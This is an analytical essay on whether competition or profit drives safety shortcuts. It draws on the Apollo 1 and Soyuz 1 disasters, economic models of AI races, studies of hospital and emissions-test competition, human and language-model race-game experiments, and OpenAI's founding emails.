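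On 27 January 1967, the crew of Apollo 1, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were in their spacecraft on the launch pad in Florida, rehearsing for a launch less than a month away. A fire started, probably from an electrical fault, and spread rapidly because the cabin contained pure oxygen at high pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove and opened inwards, so the pressure from the fire held it shut, and all three men suffocated.

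The official inquiries agree on how the spacecraft became so dangerous. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) reports that the people responsible had not classified the test as hazardous, so no properly trained and equipped rescue crew was standing by. Earlier spacecraft had used pure oxygen for hundreds of hours without a fire. The committee thought this had made people complacent, and could find "no other explanation" for why hundreds of trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger.

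NASA chose the spacecraft's most dangerous features to make the crew safer, not to save time, but it overlooked what could happen on the ground. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, its engineers chose pure oxygen because they concluded that a single gas would be safer, simpler and lighter than a mixture. They considered the risk of fire, but mostly of a fire in space. They rejected a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident during a flight.

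Apollo 1 is a weaker example of a safety shortcut than it first appears, because most people at NASA thought the test was safe. But in September 1966, an executive at General Electric warned the manager of the spacecraft program about fires on the ground. Three weeks before the accident, NASA's medical director for crewed flight complained that hazardous materials were harder to keep out of Apollo than out of earlier spacecraft.

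There is also good evidence that the program was under time pressure. North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, had missed so many deadlines that NASA had to reschedule the whole program, according to an internal review described in *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*. Staff changed the procedures for the fatal test at the last minute and agreed the changes only verbally. But the board that NASA set up to investigate the accident found that these changes had not contributed to it.

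Whether this pressure caused the deaths is disputed. In *Murder on Pad 34*, Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety while denying that it was in a race. *Chariots for Apollo* calls such charges sensationalistic and replies that schedules were "not the whole story". It cites as evidence an interview from a few weeks before the fire, in which Grissom said that "the conquest of space is worth the risk of life" and hoped that an accident would not delay the program. The interview shows that he accepted the danger, but not that the schedule had nothing to do with it.

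The investigating board did not blame the schedule, but most of its members worked for NASA, so the omission isn't strong evidence either way. The board concluded that the Apollo team had been so devoted to the hard problems of space travel that it neglected "certain mundane but equally vital questions of crew safety". A deadline could cause such neglect by leaving people less attention to spare, but so could the difficulty of the work. Nobody has shown that NASA would have noticed the danger on a slower schedule.

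Once NASA recognised the danger, it redesigned the hatch, removed much of the flammable material and flew no Apollo crew until October 1968, although this left little time to meet Kennedy's deadline. The delay also helped other parts of the program that were running late.

The Soviet Union launched its new spacecraft, Soyuz 1, on 23 April 1967, with Vladimir Komarov aboard. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, the craft began to tumble on its second day and Komarov had trouble positioning it to return to Earth. He got through re-entry, but the parachute lines tangled and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

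Soyuz 1 looks more like a safety shortcut than Apollo 1 does, because the uncrewed test flights before it had gone badly and the Soviet program put a man aboard anyway. Why it did so is less certain. In a popular version, political leaders insisted on launching in time for an anniversary, despite a long list of known faults. Much of this comes from recollections published decades later, and the more dramatic details are disputed. It is also unclear how much the Americans' progress mattered at that moment. Their program had been grounded for three months, which gave the Soviet Union more time but also a chance to pull ahead.

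### Is every prize a kind of profit?

Someone who thinks profit is the real cause could object that money was involved in all of these cases. Scientists need recognition to get grants and promotions, NASA needed a budget, and its contractors were paid.

The objection is strongest for the contractors. North American Aviation had shareholders, and the Senate committee found that its workmanship and quality control were poor. After the fire, investigators found a wrench socket inside the spacecraft. If the company did careless work to protect its earnings, it was seeking profit in the ordinary sense. But the committee did not say this was the reason, and a badly managed company can do careless work without saving any money. The company's earnings also don't explain why the United States wanted to reach the Moon by 1970.

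Congress paid for Apollo because the country wanted to beat the Soviet Union, so the argument about budgets reverses cause and effect. NASA did want the money, and it may have kept to its schedule partly to keep receiving it. But if politicians had stopped caring about beating the Soviet Union, most of the money would probably have gone too.

Racing is harder to separate from profit-seeking in scientists' careers. Losing a race does harm scientists, although less than they might fear. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), teams that lost were 2.6% less likely to publish their work. But a grant is money for the organisation that receives it, so a laboratory that rushes a paper to win one is seeking profit even on a narrow definition. The comparison with structural-genomics groups can't rule this out. One of those groups describes itself as "less influenced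 by personal, institutional or commercial gain", so it may have differed from ordinary laboratories in its interest in money as well as in priority. Some of the ordinary laboratories also belonged to companies.

Scientists can care about being first even when they have little money at stake. Charles Darwin was rich and didn't need a university post, yet he was distraught when Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing a theory very like his own. Hill and Stein mention that Darwin also complained about the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a new species, because it put "a premium on hasty and careless work". Someone who described a species first, even badly, was rewarded with their name in a catalogue. Two anecdotes can't show how common such motives are, but they make it hard to believe that people race only for money.

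Someone could defend the objection by counting Darwin's reputation as profit, along with anything else a person might want, but this changes what the claim means. If any reward counts as profit, people who race for a reward are racing for profit by definition, and no evidence about scientists, astronauts or AI labs could show otherwise. Everyone at the structural-genomics groups and the ordinary laboratories wanted something, so a desire for profit in this broad sense also can't explain why only one kind of laboratory hurried.

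The narrower claim, that people would stop rushing if the money were gone, could be tested by checking whether scientists with permanent jobs and secure funding still hurry when they hear of a rival. If they did, money would be a poor explanation of their haste; otherwise, the claim would hold for them.

The broad definition also obscures what a remedy changes. Some journals now promise to treat a paper the same way even if a rival has just published a similar result. Scientists then lose less by coming second, so they have less reason to hurry, though they want recognition and grants just as much as before.

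## How a winner-take-all market makes profit the prize of a race

If the first company to reach a market keeps most of the customers, a company that wants to make money has to hurry. Choi and colleagues used a model of a single developer to show how a firm without rivals can release a product too soon. They added a second firm to see when competition makes companies hurry.

### Two firms with a perfect test

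Two developers with similar products each face the same choice as the single developer, to release now or to test for one period first. As before, a safe product that has the market to itself earns $1 billion a period, and an unsafe one costs its owner $2 billion in liability. If both developers release at the same time, they split the customers equally, so each gets half the profit or half the liability. But if one releases first and its product turns out to be safe, it keeps more than half of the customers when its rival releases.

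Suppose the two products are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and there is a 40% chance that they are unsafe. Suppose also that the test always detects an unsafe product and that the two periods count equally.

A single company that owned both products would test them. If it released them now, it would have a 60% chance of earning $1 billion and a 40% chance of paying $2 billion, an expected loss of $200 million in the first period. It would learn just as much from testing, without that loss. In the second period it can expect $600 million either way.

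Now suppose that two companies own the products. The table shows what each can expect to make over both periods, in millions of dollars.

| First mover's share | Both wait | It releases, rival waits | It waits, rival releases | Both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 300 | 340 | 60 | 200 |
| **75%** | 300 | 250 | 150 | 200 |
| **60%** | 300 | 160 | 240 | 200 |

If the first mover keeps 90% of the market, a firm that releases while its rival waits loses $200 million at first but then expects $540 million. Its overall gain of $340 million is more than the $300 million it would make if both waited. The firm that waited makes only $60 million, but would have made $200 million if it had also released. Each firm therefore does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both release without using the perfect test they have, and each makes $100 million less than if both had waited.

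Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. The single owner wants money just as much as the two rivals do, yet it would have run the test, so the desire for profit alone can't explain the shortcut. Competition alone can't explain it either, because the rivals care about the 90% share only for the money it brings.

What a firm gains by going first is the extra share of a market that it would otherwise have split equally. Let *k* be the first mover's share, *s* the chance that both products are safe and *B* the profit per period. The gain from pre-empting the rival is

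*s* × (*k* − ½) × *B*

The cost is the loss that a firm can expect from selling an untested product for one period. If *p* is the chance that the product is unsafe and *L* is the liability, this loss is

*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *B*

With a perfect test, both firms are certain to release early if the gain is larger than the loss. In the example, the gain is $240 million and the loss is $200 million.

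If the first mover keeps only 75%, the gain falls to $150 million and it no longer pays to release before a rival that is waiting. Two firms that expect each other to wait will both wait. But a firm that expects its rival to release now will make $200 million by releasing too and only $150 million by waiting. Releasing alongside a rival carries half the expected loss of releasing alone, because the firm has only half of the market in the first period. Early release can then happen whenever the gain is more than half of the expected loss from releasing alone.

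Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out. Both firms would prefer that neither released early, but a convincing rumour that one was about to launch could make the other launch too. At a share of 60%, both firms run the test despite this fear.

The similarity of the products also matters, because a head start is valuable only if the rival eventually has a safe product to sell. If the two products' risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would fall from 60% to 36%. Going first with a 90% share would then gain a developer $144 million, too little to make early release certain but enough for the fear of missing out to cause it. Choi and colleagues therefore expect more racing when developers build on the same few methods, as AI labs largely do.

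Competition makes a difference only at certain levels of risk. With identical products and a 90% share for the first mover, a single owner would skip the test and release now if the risk were below 33%, because it would expect to make money even in the first period. Between 33% and 41%, the single owner would run the test and the two rivals would not. Between 41% and 47%, the rivals skip the test only if they expect each other to, and above 47% they run it. In this model, two competing labs that both skipped the test at a risk of 25% would have done so even without a rival, so it would be a mistake to blame the race.

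### When each firm wants the other to go first

Competition can also make firms move more slowly than is best for the firms themselves. Suppose the test catches only 85% of unsafe products and the first mover keeps 60% of the market. The risk is still 40%, and the products are still either both safe or both unsafe.

If both firms wait, each can expect $189 million, which is less than before because the tests sometimes miss an unsafe product. If one firm releases first, it can expect $160 million. Its rival then learns for certain, at no cost, whether its own product is safe, and can expect $240 million. Each firm would like the other to go first, so neither does. Together they could expect $22 million more if at least one of them did.

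Firms in this position do the opposite of racing and wait to release. Choi and colleagues find that this tends to happen at higher levels of risk than the race to the bottom, and that at still higher levels no firm wants to release early, with or without competition. A firm may also wait because it hopes its rival's product will fail and leave it the whole market.

This kind of waiting costs the firms money, but it may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that society does best when no firm releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm and the two periods count about equally.

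The model leaves out at least two things that matter for advanced AI. In the model, firms choose when to release a product, but not how much to spend on making it safe. It also assumes that a catastrophe hurts the public and the firm that caused it, but does not hurt the rival. A lab that expected to suffer from a rival's disaster would have less reason to do nothing while the rival took risks.

### How the number of firms matters

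*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, fills both gaps. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe harms every firm, including those that did not cause it.

A simplified example shows why such firms might race to build something that could harm them all. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of working, which earns the winner $10 billion, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $10 billion. If two equal firms race, each has a 40% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 20% chance of losing $10 billion. Each firm's expected gain is therefore $4 billion minus $2 billion, or $2 billion.

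With five firms, each has only a 16% chance of winning safely, worth $1.6 billion, while the catastrophe still costs it an expected $2 billion. Each firm therefore expects to lose $0.4 billion, and all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the others continue gives up its chance of winning and still faces the catastrophe, so its expected loss rises to $2 billion. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

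Above a certain number of firms, then, the desire for profit gives each firm a reason to prefer winning to losing, but no longer gives anyone a reason to want AGI. The preference for winning is enough to keep the race going, because no firm can stop it by leaving.

The example keeps the danger fixed, but in the model the danger grows as more firms enter, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, since they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many.

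A company may even gain by committing itself to caution. The model implies that if one company could convince the others it would move cautiously, they would slow down too, and all of them might end up better off. The others would be hard to convince, since a company that promised caution and then sped up could win the race.

Economists don't agree that more competitors mean more danger. Mattias Polborn, another of the three economists behind the AGI model, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), a study of races such as the one between the American and German nuclear weapons programmes in the Second World War. In that model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. The level of danger depends on the most reckless competitor, even if the others care less about winning.

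In both models, having a rival can be more dangerous than having none. Their results differ on whether a tenth competitor is worse than a second, so it would be unwise to base a decision about a particular merger of AI labs on either model alone.

### Whether AI is a winner-take-all market

All these results depend on the value of being first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms see enormous value in it, and Choi and colleagues assume that the first mover keeps more than half of the market. It is much less certain that these assumptions hold for AI than that the mathematics is correct.

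One of several reasons Choi and colleagues give for their assumption is that a popular model improves with use. People's questions and corrections help the developer train the next version, especially on unusual requests its staff would never have thought of. The better model then attracts more users. But Choi and colleagues also cite Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that this advantage can be weak if rivals can get the same data or if a model soon learns most of what its users can teach it.

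Switching costs may be more important. A company that has built its software around one lab's model has to rebuild and retest that software to use another's, and an assistant that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. Customers might stay with a lab long after a rival has a better model.

A lab can also use its best model to help build the next one. Choi and colleagues cite Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who think this could let a leader pull further ahead until it dominates the market. If so, being early could be worth a great deal. But a lab can gain this advantage without selling the model, so it has a reason to rush training and internal use, where a test before public release would come too late to help.

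Choi and colleagues also mention the rising cost of training, which reduces the number of labs the market can support. This seems a weaker argument for a first-mover advantage, since high costs favour rich companies whether or not they are early.

The record so far gives some reason to doubt that the AI market is winner-take-all. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the most capable public model at some time in the past few years, and companies such as DeepSeek have given away models that were not far behind. If a small lead permanently brought most of the reward, competition this close would probably not have lasted so long.

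However, a short technical lead can still give a lab a large first-mover advantage. A lab might be ahead for only six weeks but sign up large customers in that time and keep them for years. The most useful evidence would be how many customers a lab loses in the first few months after a rival overtakes it, because being first is worth little if most of them leave that quickly.

Frequent overtaking is also consistent with both possibilities. Leads may be worth so little that no lab defends them, or so much that every lab spends whatever it takes to get back in front.

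If leads bring only a small and temporary advantage, the labs may instead be racing for the lasting lead that AGI might bring. A lab that expected this would want to stay near the front, because it couldn't know when AGI would arrive. The money it earned from any one temporary lead would matter less than its position when a lead became lasting. The lab's expectations could lead it to race even if they were wrong.

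Firms may release early even if the market isn't winner-take-all. In the two-firm example at a 40% risk, early release is possible if the first mover keeps more than 67% of the market, and certain if it keeps more than 83%. At a 35% risk, a share of 58% is enough to make it certain. When waiting is only slightly better than releasing now, a modest advantage from going first can change the decision.

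### When rivalry makes products safer

In most industries, people expect competition to improve products, and safety is not obviously an exception. If buyers want a safe product and can tell which one is safe, a company that cuts corners on safety will lose customers to one that doesn't. Studies of English hospitals and of vehicle inspections in New York suggest when competition improves safety and when it fails to.

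*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) studied a reform of England's National Health Service. Before 2006, doctors usually sent patients to the local hospital, and local health authorities negotiated prices with it. From 2006, doctors had to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals. The government also set a fixed price for almost every treatment and gave patients more information about hospital quality.

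The reform had little effect on hospitals with no others nearby, since their patients still had little real choice. Gaynor and colleagues could therefore compare hospitals with more and fewer potential rivals, about 160 in all, before and after the reform. Hospitals with more rivals nearby had higher death rates from heart attacks than those with fewer before the reform, and lower rates afterwards.

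Survival after a heart attack was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of a 2013 paper by Gaynor and colleagues. The hospitals with more competition achieved this without a detectable increase in spending. Gaynor and colleagues valued the reduction in deaths at about $479 million a year.

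Someone having a heart attack rarely compares hospitals first, so the death rate is useful here mainly as a sign of how well a hospital is run. Gaynor and colleagues also cite a less encouraging study of older patients in the Los Angeles area, which found more deaths where hospitals had more competition. They add that theory predicts better quality from competition only if prices are fixed. When hospitals can compete on price, they may save money on care that patients can't easily judge.

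The emissions tests show competition working in the other direction. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 licensed garages and other private facilities in New York State. The law requires drivers to have their cars tested, but most drivers just want to pass. A mechanic who fails a car may lose a customer whose repairs and servicing are worth thousands of dollars a year.

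A mechanic can easily cheat by making a temporary adjustment to a dirty car or testing a clean car in its place. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

Bennett and colleagues found that facilities with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each additional competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New facilities, which had few customers and a high risk of going out of business, were more likely than established ones to respond to competition by being lenient. Facilities whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

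To check whether places with more garages simply had cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues compared cars that took different emissions tests. Older cars took a tailpipe test that is easy to rig, while from 2004 cars built in 1996 or later had a computerised check. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which suggests that cheating was at least part of the explanation. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of car makers that also linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

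Prices were fixed for both the hospitals and the emissions tests, so providers had to attract people by giving them more of what they wanted. More competition among hospitals saved lives, because patients wanted to survive and would themselves suffer from bad care. Drivers wanted a certificate, and their exhaust mostly harmed other people, so more competition among emissions testers increased pollution.

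Neither the hospitals nor the garages were racing, because neither gained much by acting before the others. The hospitals had no shareholders, although the reforms let some keep any surplus, and their staff told a government panel that they wanted their hospitals to become known as the best. Structural biologists also compete for reputation, and that competition makes their work worse. But credit in structural biology goes to whoever publishes first, while a hospital can build its reputation by treating patients well for years.

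AI products can harm both their customers and other people. If a model deletes a customer's files or invents facts in a legal document, the customer can take its business elsewhere, so competition should make labs work hard to prevent such failures. But if a model helps a stranger attack a power station, most of the harm falls on people who never bought anything from the lab. Some customers may even prefer a model with fewer safeguards because it refuses fewer requests, just as drivers prefer a lenient mechanic. Competition could therefore make AI more reliable for its users while making it more dangerous for everyone else.

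Even customers who care about catastrophic risks may reward haste. They can't inspect a model themselves, so they may judge its safety by how long it has been in use without a disaster. Choi and colleagues note that part of the first mover's larger share can be a premium for a product that has already proved safe. A firm that delays its release to run more tests doesn't have that track record.

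## What happens when people and language models play a race game

Theoretical models of AI races predict what players would do if they calculated their interests correctly. Two 2026 experiments put real players in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play the game for money. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) then gave the same game to language models and compared their moves with the people's.

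### The rules

Each player runs an imaginary company. In every round, both players choose at the same time between a safe move, which takes the company 1 step forward, and an unsafe move, which takes it 1.5 steps. The round also pays each player a little money, in experimental currency units (ECUs) worth 2 pence each:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
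| **Player plays unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average, but the players never know which round will be the last. Whoever has taken more steps wins a prize of 100 ECUs (£2). If the players tie, they get 50 ECUs each.

Only players who win or tie risk a setback, which wipes out everything they have earned in the race. The chance of a setback is a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of the player's moves that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who played unsafe in a third of the rounds has a 20% chance of losing everything. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with maximums of 10%, 60% and 90%.

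### What one unsafe move is worth

An unsafe move earns a player 1.4 ECUs more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the rival does. The two players share 4 ECUs in proportion to their speed, and a safe player then pays 1 ECU for precautions. An unsafe player therefore saves 1 ECU on safety and takes the other 0.4 from the rival by moving faster. Without a rival, a player would get all 4 ECUs at either speed, so an unsafe move would gain only the 1 ECU saved on safety.

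An unsafe move also brings an extra half step, whose value depends on how the race stands. The table shows how many ECUs a player gains or loses by playing unsafe instead of safe in the ninth round, if that round turns out to be the last, the rival plays safe in it and the maximum setback risk is 60%. In earlier rounds, both players have played safe except for the unsafe moves that put one of them ahead.

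| Player's position | Extra round payment | Extra prize | Cost of added setback risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level** | +1.4 | +50 | −7.4 | +44.0 |
| **Half a step behind** | +1.4 | +50 | −4.0 | +47.4 |
| **1.5 steps behind** | +1.4 | 0 | 0 | +1.4 |
| **1.5 steps ahead** | +1.4 | 0 | −7.9 | −6.5 |

When the players are level, the unsafe move earns about 3 pence immediately and another £1 by turning a tie into a win. The gain from the race is about 36 times the immediate payment.

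The calculation separates what the game pays for an unsafe move itself from what it pays for finishing ahead. Both payments are money, so a player who cares only about money wants both, and so does a player who also enjoys beating someone. The calculation therefore doesn't show that players in this position make unsafe moves almost entirely because of racing and hardly at all for profit.

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the setback risk, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Every player in their experiment had a rival, could win a prize of 100 ECUs and earned an extra 1.4 ECUs for each unsafe move.

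A version that gave each player 50 ECUs regardless of progress would remove most of the contest. If both players still faced the setback risk, someone who cared only about money would play unsafe in every round at a maximum risk of 10%, and safe in every round at 60% or 90%. If real players also stopped making unsafe moves at the higher risks, that would be good evidence that the contest had caused those moves.

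### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished the experiment. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on the race and on an earlier gamble.

Unsafe moves were common at every level of risk. From the second round on, the average player made them 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but there was almost no difference. They also expected a player's willingness to gamble, measured by a choice among six bets, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not.

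Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and its players made significantly more unsafe moves. But 69% of these players were South African, compared with 23% of the players in the 60% version. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the difference in unsafe moves was no longer statistically significant.

When the maximum risk is 90%, two players who always play unsafe can expect about 7 ECUs each, compared with 59 if both always play safe. But a player who always plays safe against a rival who never does can expect only about 5. This is the same trap that Armstrong and colleagues described in their model of racing teams. When the maximum risk is 10%, there is no trap, because two unsafe players can expect 61 ECUs each, slightly more than two safe ones.

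The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next move. The odds of an unsafe move (the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one) were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made an unsafe move. The immediate payment can't explain this, because it is 1.4 ECUs whatever the rival does.

Having a rival therefore seems to matter, although the race may not be the reason. People also copy each other's moves in repeated games with no finishing line, so a player who answers one unsafe move with another may be retaliating rather than racing. The evidence is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others in general, the estimated effect was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance.

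### What falling behind adds

The prize stays at 100 ECUs throughout the race, while a player's position changes from round to round. If people's choices depended only on the size of the prize, their position would make no difference. Any effect of position must come from the rules about who gets the money.

Fernández Domingos and Han report that players who were behind tended to make more unsafe moves and players who were ahead made fewer. Someone who wanted only money would often do the same. In the earlier example, an unsafe move is worth more to a player half a step behind than to one who is level, and it loses money for a player with a comfortable lead. This pattern is therefore evidence that people respond to the contest, but not that they want more than money from it.

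Players who fell behind may not have been trying to catch up. A player with no hope of winning can collect the extra 1.4 ECUs at no risk, because losers never suffer setbacks. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player can even earn more by losing on purpose. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player who opens with one safe move and then always plays unsafe stays half a step behind and can expect about 17 ECUs, compared with only 7 for a player who keeps level. The player who stays behind has given up on winning to earn more, but after the first round makes the same moves as one who is racing. Unlike a losing player in the game, a real lab in last place can still cause a disaster.

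The statistical evidence for the effect is fragile. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their registered predictions had failed. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead made fewer unsafe moves, but this association was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis included the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to make another. This may be because people who keep making unsafe moves get ahead by doing so.

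A study of professionals competing for large rewards gives the idea some independent support. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, and that those further back took less. This is consistent with people gambling when a prize is within reach. But winning a tournament brings both money and glory, so this study can't separate the two either.

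### Paying to win nothing

A simpler kind of experiment does separate profit-seeking from racing. In a typical contest experiment, each player chooses how much to spend, and their chance of winning the prize equals their share of the total spending. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 such studies and found that people spent significantly more than theory predicts in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%.

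One possible explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this by having groups of four play 30 rounds for a prize of 120 units and then asking how much they would spend on a contest with a prize of zero. He told them that they would have to pay what they bid and would get no money if they won. More than 40% still spent something, and those who did tended to have spent more when the prize was real.

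Some of these players may have been confused, or have got into the habit of bidding after 30 rounds. In another experiment, Sheremeta found that players spent more when he gave them more to spend, even though the extra money should not have changed their best choice. This suggests that some bids are mistakes. Still, other researchers have replicated the zero-prize result, and it is hard to explain by a desire for money. An AI race game with a prize of zero could show whether people will also accept danger just to win, but neither of the 2026 experiments included one.

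### What language models did

Pham and colleagues had each of seven language models play against itself, and compared 60 records of play per model with the records of 340 people. Over the first five rounds, 56% of people's moves were unsafe, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. All players faced the same payments and the same race, so these incentives alone don't determine how a player behaves.

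Players also differed in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe moves 33% of the time overall, but it made them in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was higher. GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54% was close to the human one, but its moves were only weakly related to its rival's previous move. People varied far more among themselves. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the records into eleven common patterns of play. People's records appeared in all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's appeared in only two.

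A language model's choices in the game are not evidence of what motivates people at AI labs, because the model can't spend its winnings. Its choices also depend heavily on wording. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks, the share of unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among human players, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to unsafe play.

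It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a model can play plausible moves without understanding their consequences.

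In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano appeared to react to falling behind much as people did. It made unsafe moves 33% of the time when it was last and 20% of the time when it was leading. But when the prompt described a risk-loving executive, it made them 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think this reversal is probably because unsafe moves put a player in the lead. The same effect could also bias the human results.

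### Small stakes and no bystanders

The people in the race game were playing for £2. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the game has no hazard externality. If unsafe moves could hurt a stranger, people might be more careful, or they might be less careful because the harm would fall on someone else.

A different AI race game, in which a setback took money from a bystander, could give quite different results, because the effect of competition on moral behaviour can depend on the design of the experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked 45 research teams to design their own experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, for example by cheating or giving less to charity, and ran all of the designs with a total of 18,123 people. On average, competition made behaviour worse, but only by about 0.09 standard deviations.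 The true effect varied between designs by about twice that much. Four designs found strong evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one found strong evidence that it made them behave better.

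## How racing makes a lab seek profit

A real lab has to pay to compete, unlike the players in the race game, who could keep playing even if they earned nothing. The computing power needed to train a competitive model is expensive, and people who can put up that much money usually want a return. A lab that enters the race for reasons other than profit can therefore end up seeking profit to stay in it.

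OpenAI is the best-documented case because a lawsuit made many of its founders' private emails public. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million, later sued two other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* arranges the emails by date, along with others that OpenAI published in its own defence. The collection is incomplete because both sides chose which emails to present, but the people who wrote them didn't know that a court would read them.

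### A charity founded to beat Google

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI therefore began as an attempt to win a race for control over how the world would use AI. Altman suggested that a non-profit should own the technology.

He also tried to stop money from influencing the research. The staff would receive salaries and shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he then ran, so their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". When OpenAI launched that December, it said it had no obligation to generate financial returns.

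Altman was trying to win over a rich donor, so his emails don't prove what he privately wanted. But founding a charity would have been an odd way to start if the group had mainly wanted to get rich from AI.

Competition with Google raised OpenAI's costs from the beginning. Musk wanted to announce much more than $100 million in funding, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 the next day. A few months later it was trying to hire a researcher whom Facebook paid $800,000 a year.

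OpenAI could still refuse money that came with commercial conditions. In September 2016, Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million, but wanted OpenAI to promote Microsoft's products in return. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel "nauseous", and Microsoft dropped the demand within days.

### Why computing power meant investors

In June 2017, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the cost of competing had jumped. A large cluster of computers had once let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors. The smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now 10 to 100 times larger.

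A month later, Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the processors used to train AI, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought building AGI would eventually take up to $10 billion of hardware. According to a company blog post described in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), Musk gave the non-profit under $45 million and its other donors gave over $90 million. These donations add up to a little over 1% of the $10 billion.

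A lab that needs a lot of computing power may not need investors, because it can wait for computers to improve. Sutskever predicted that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for the next four or five years. If he was right, and the price of a machine stayed the same, a training run that cost $1 billion in 2017 would have cost $10 million in 2019, which donors could have paid. His forecast was optimistic, but waiting would have saved money even if hardware improved more slowly.

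OpenAI couldn't wait for computers to get cheaper, because Sutskever wanted it to have the best results in the field every year and to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". It needed computing power to build AGI, but the race made it need that power sooner than a charity could pay for it.

The founders soon began to discuss a change of structure. In July, Brockman reported that Musk thought the non-profit might no longer be right, and that he and Sutskever agreed. When Musk sent them an article about China's plans to lead in AI, calling it perhaps "another reason to change course", Brockman proposed a for-profit company from 2018 and, at some later date, a government project. The inclusion of a government project suggests that the plan's main aim was not to get rich.

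### What the prospect of shares did to the founders

The talks broke down in September 2017, mainly over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of the company. Brockman and Sutskever feared that he would never give up that control and could end up with sole power over an AGI. Musk had the same fear about Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

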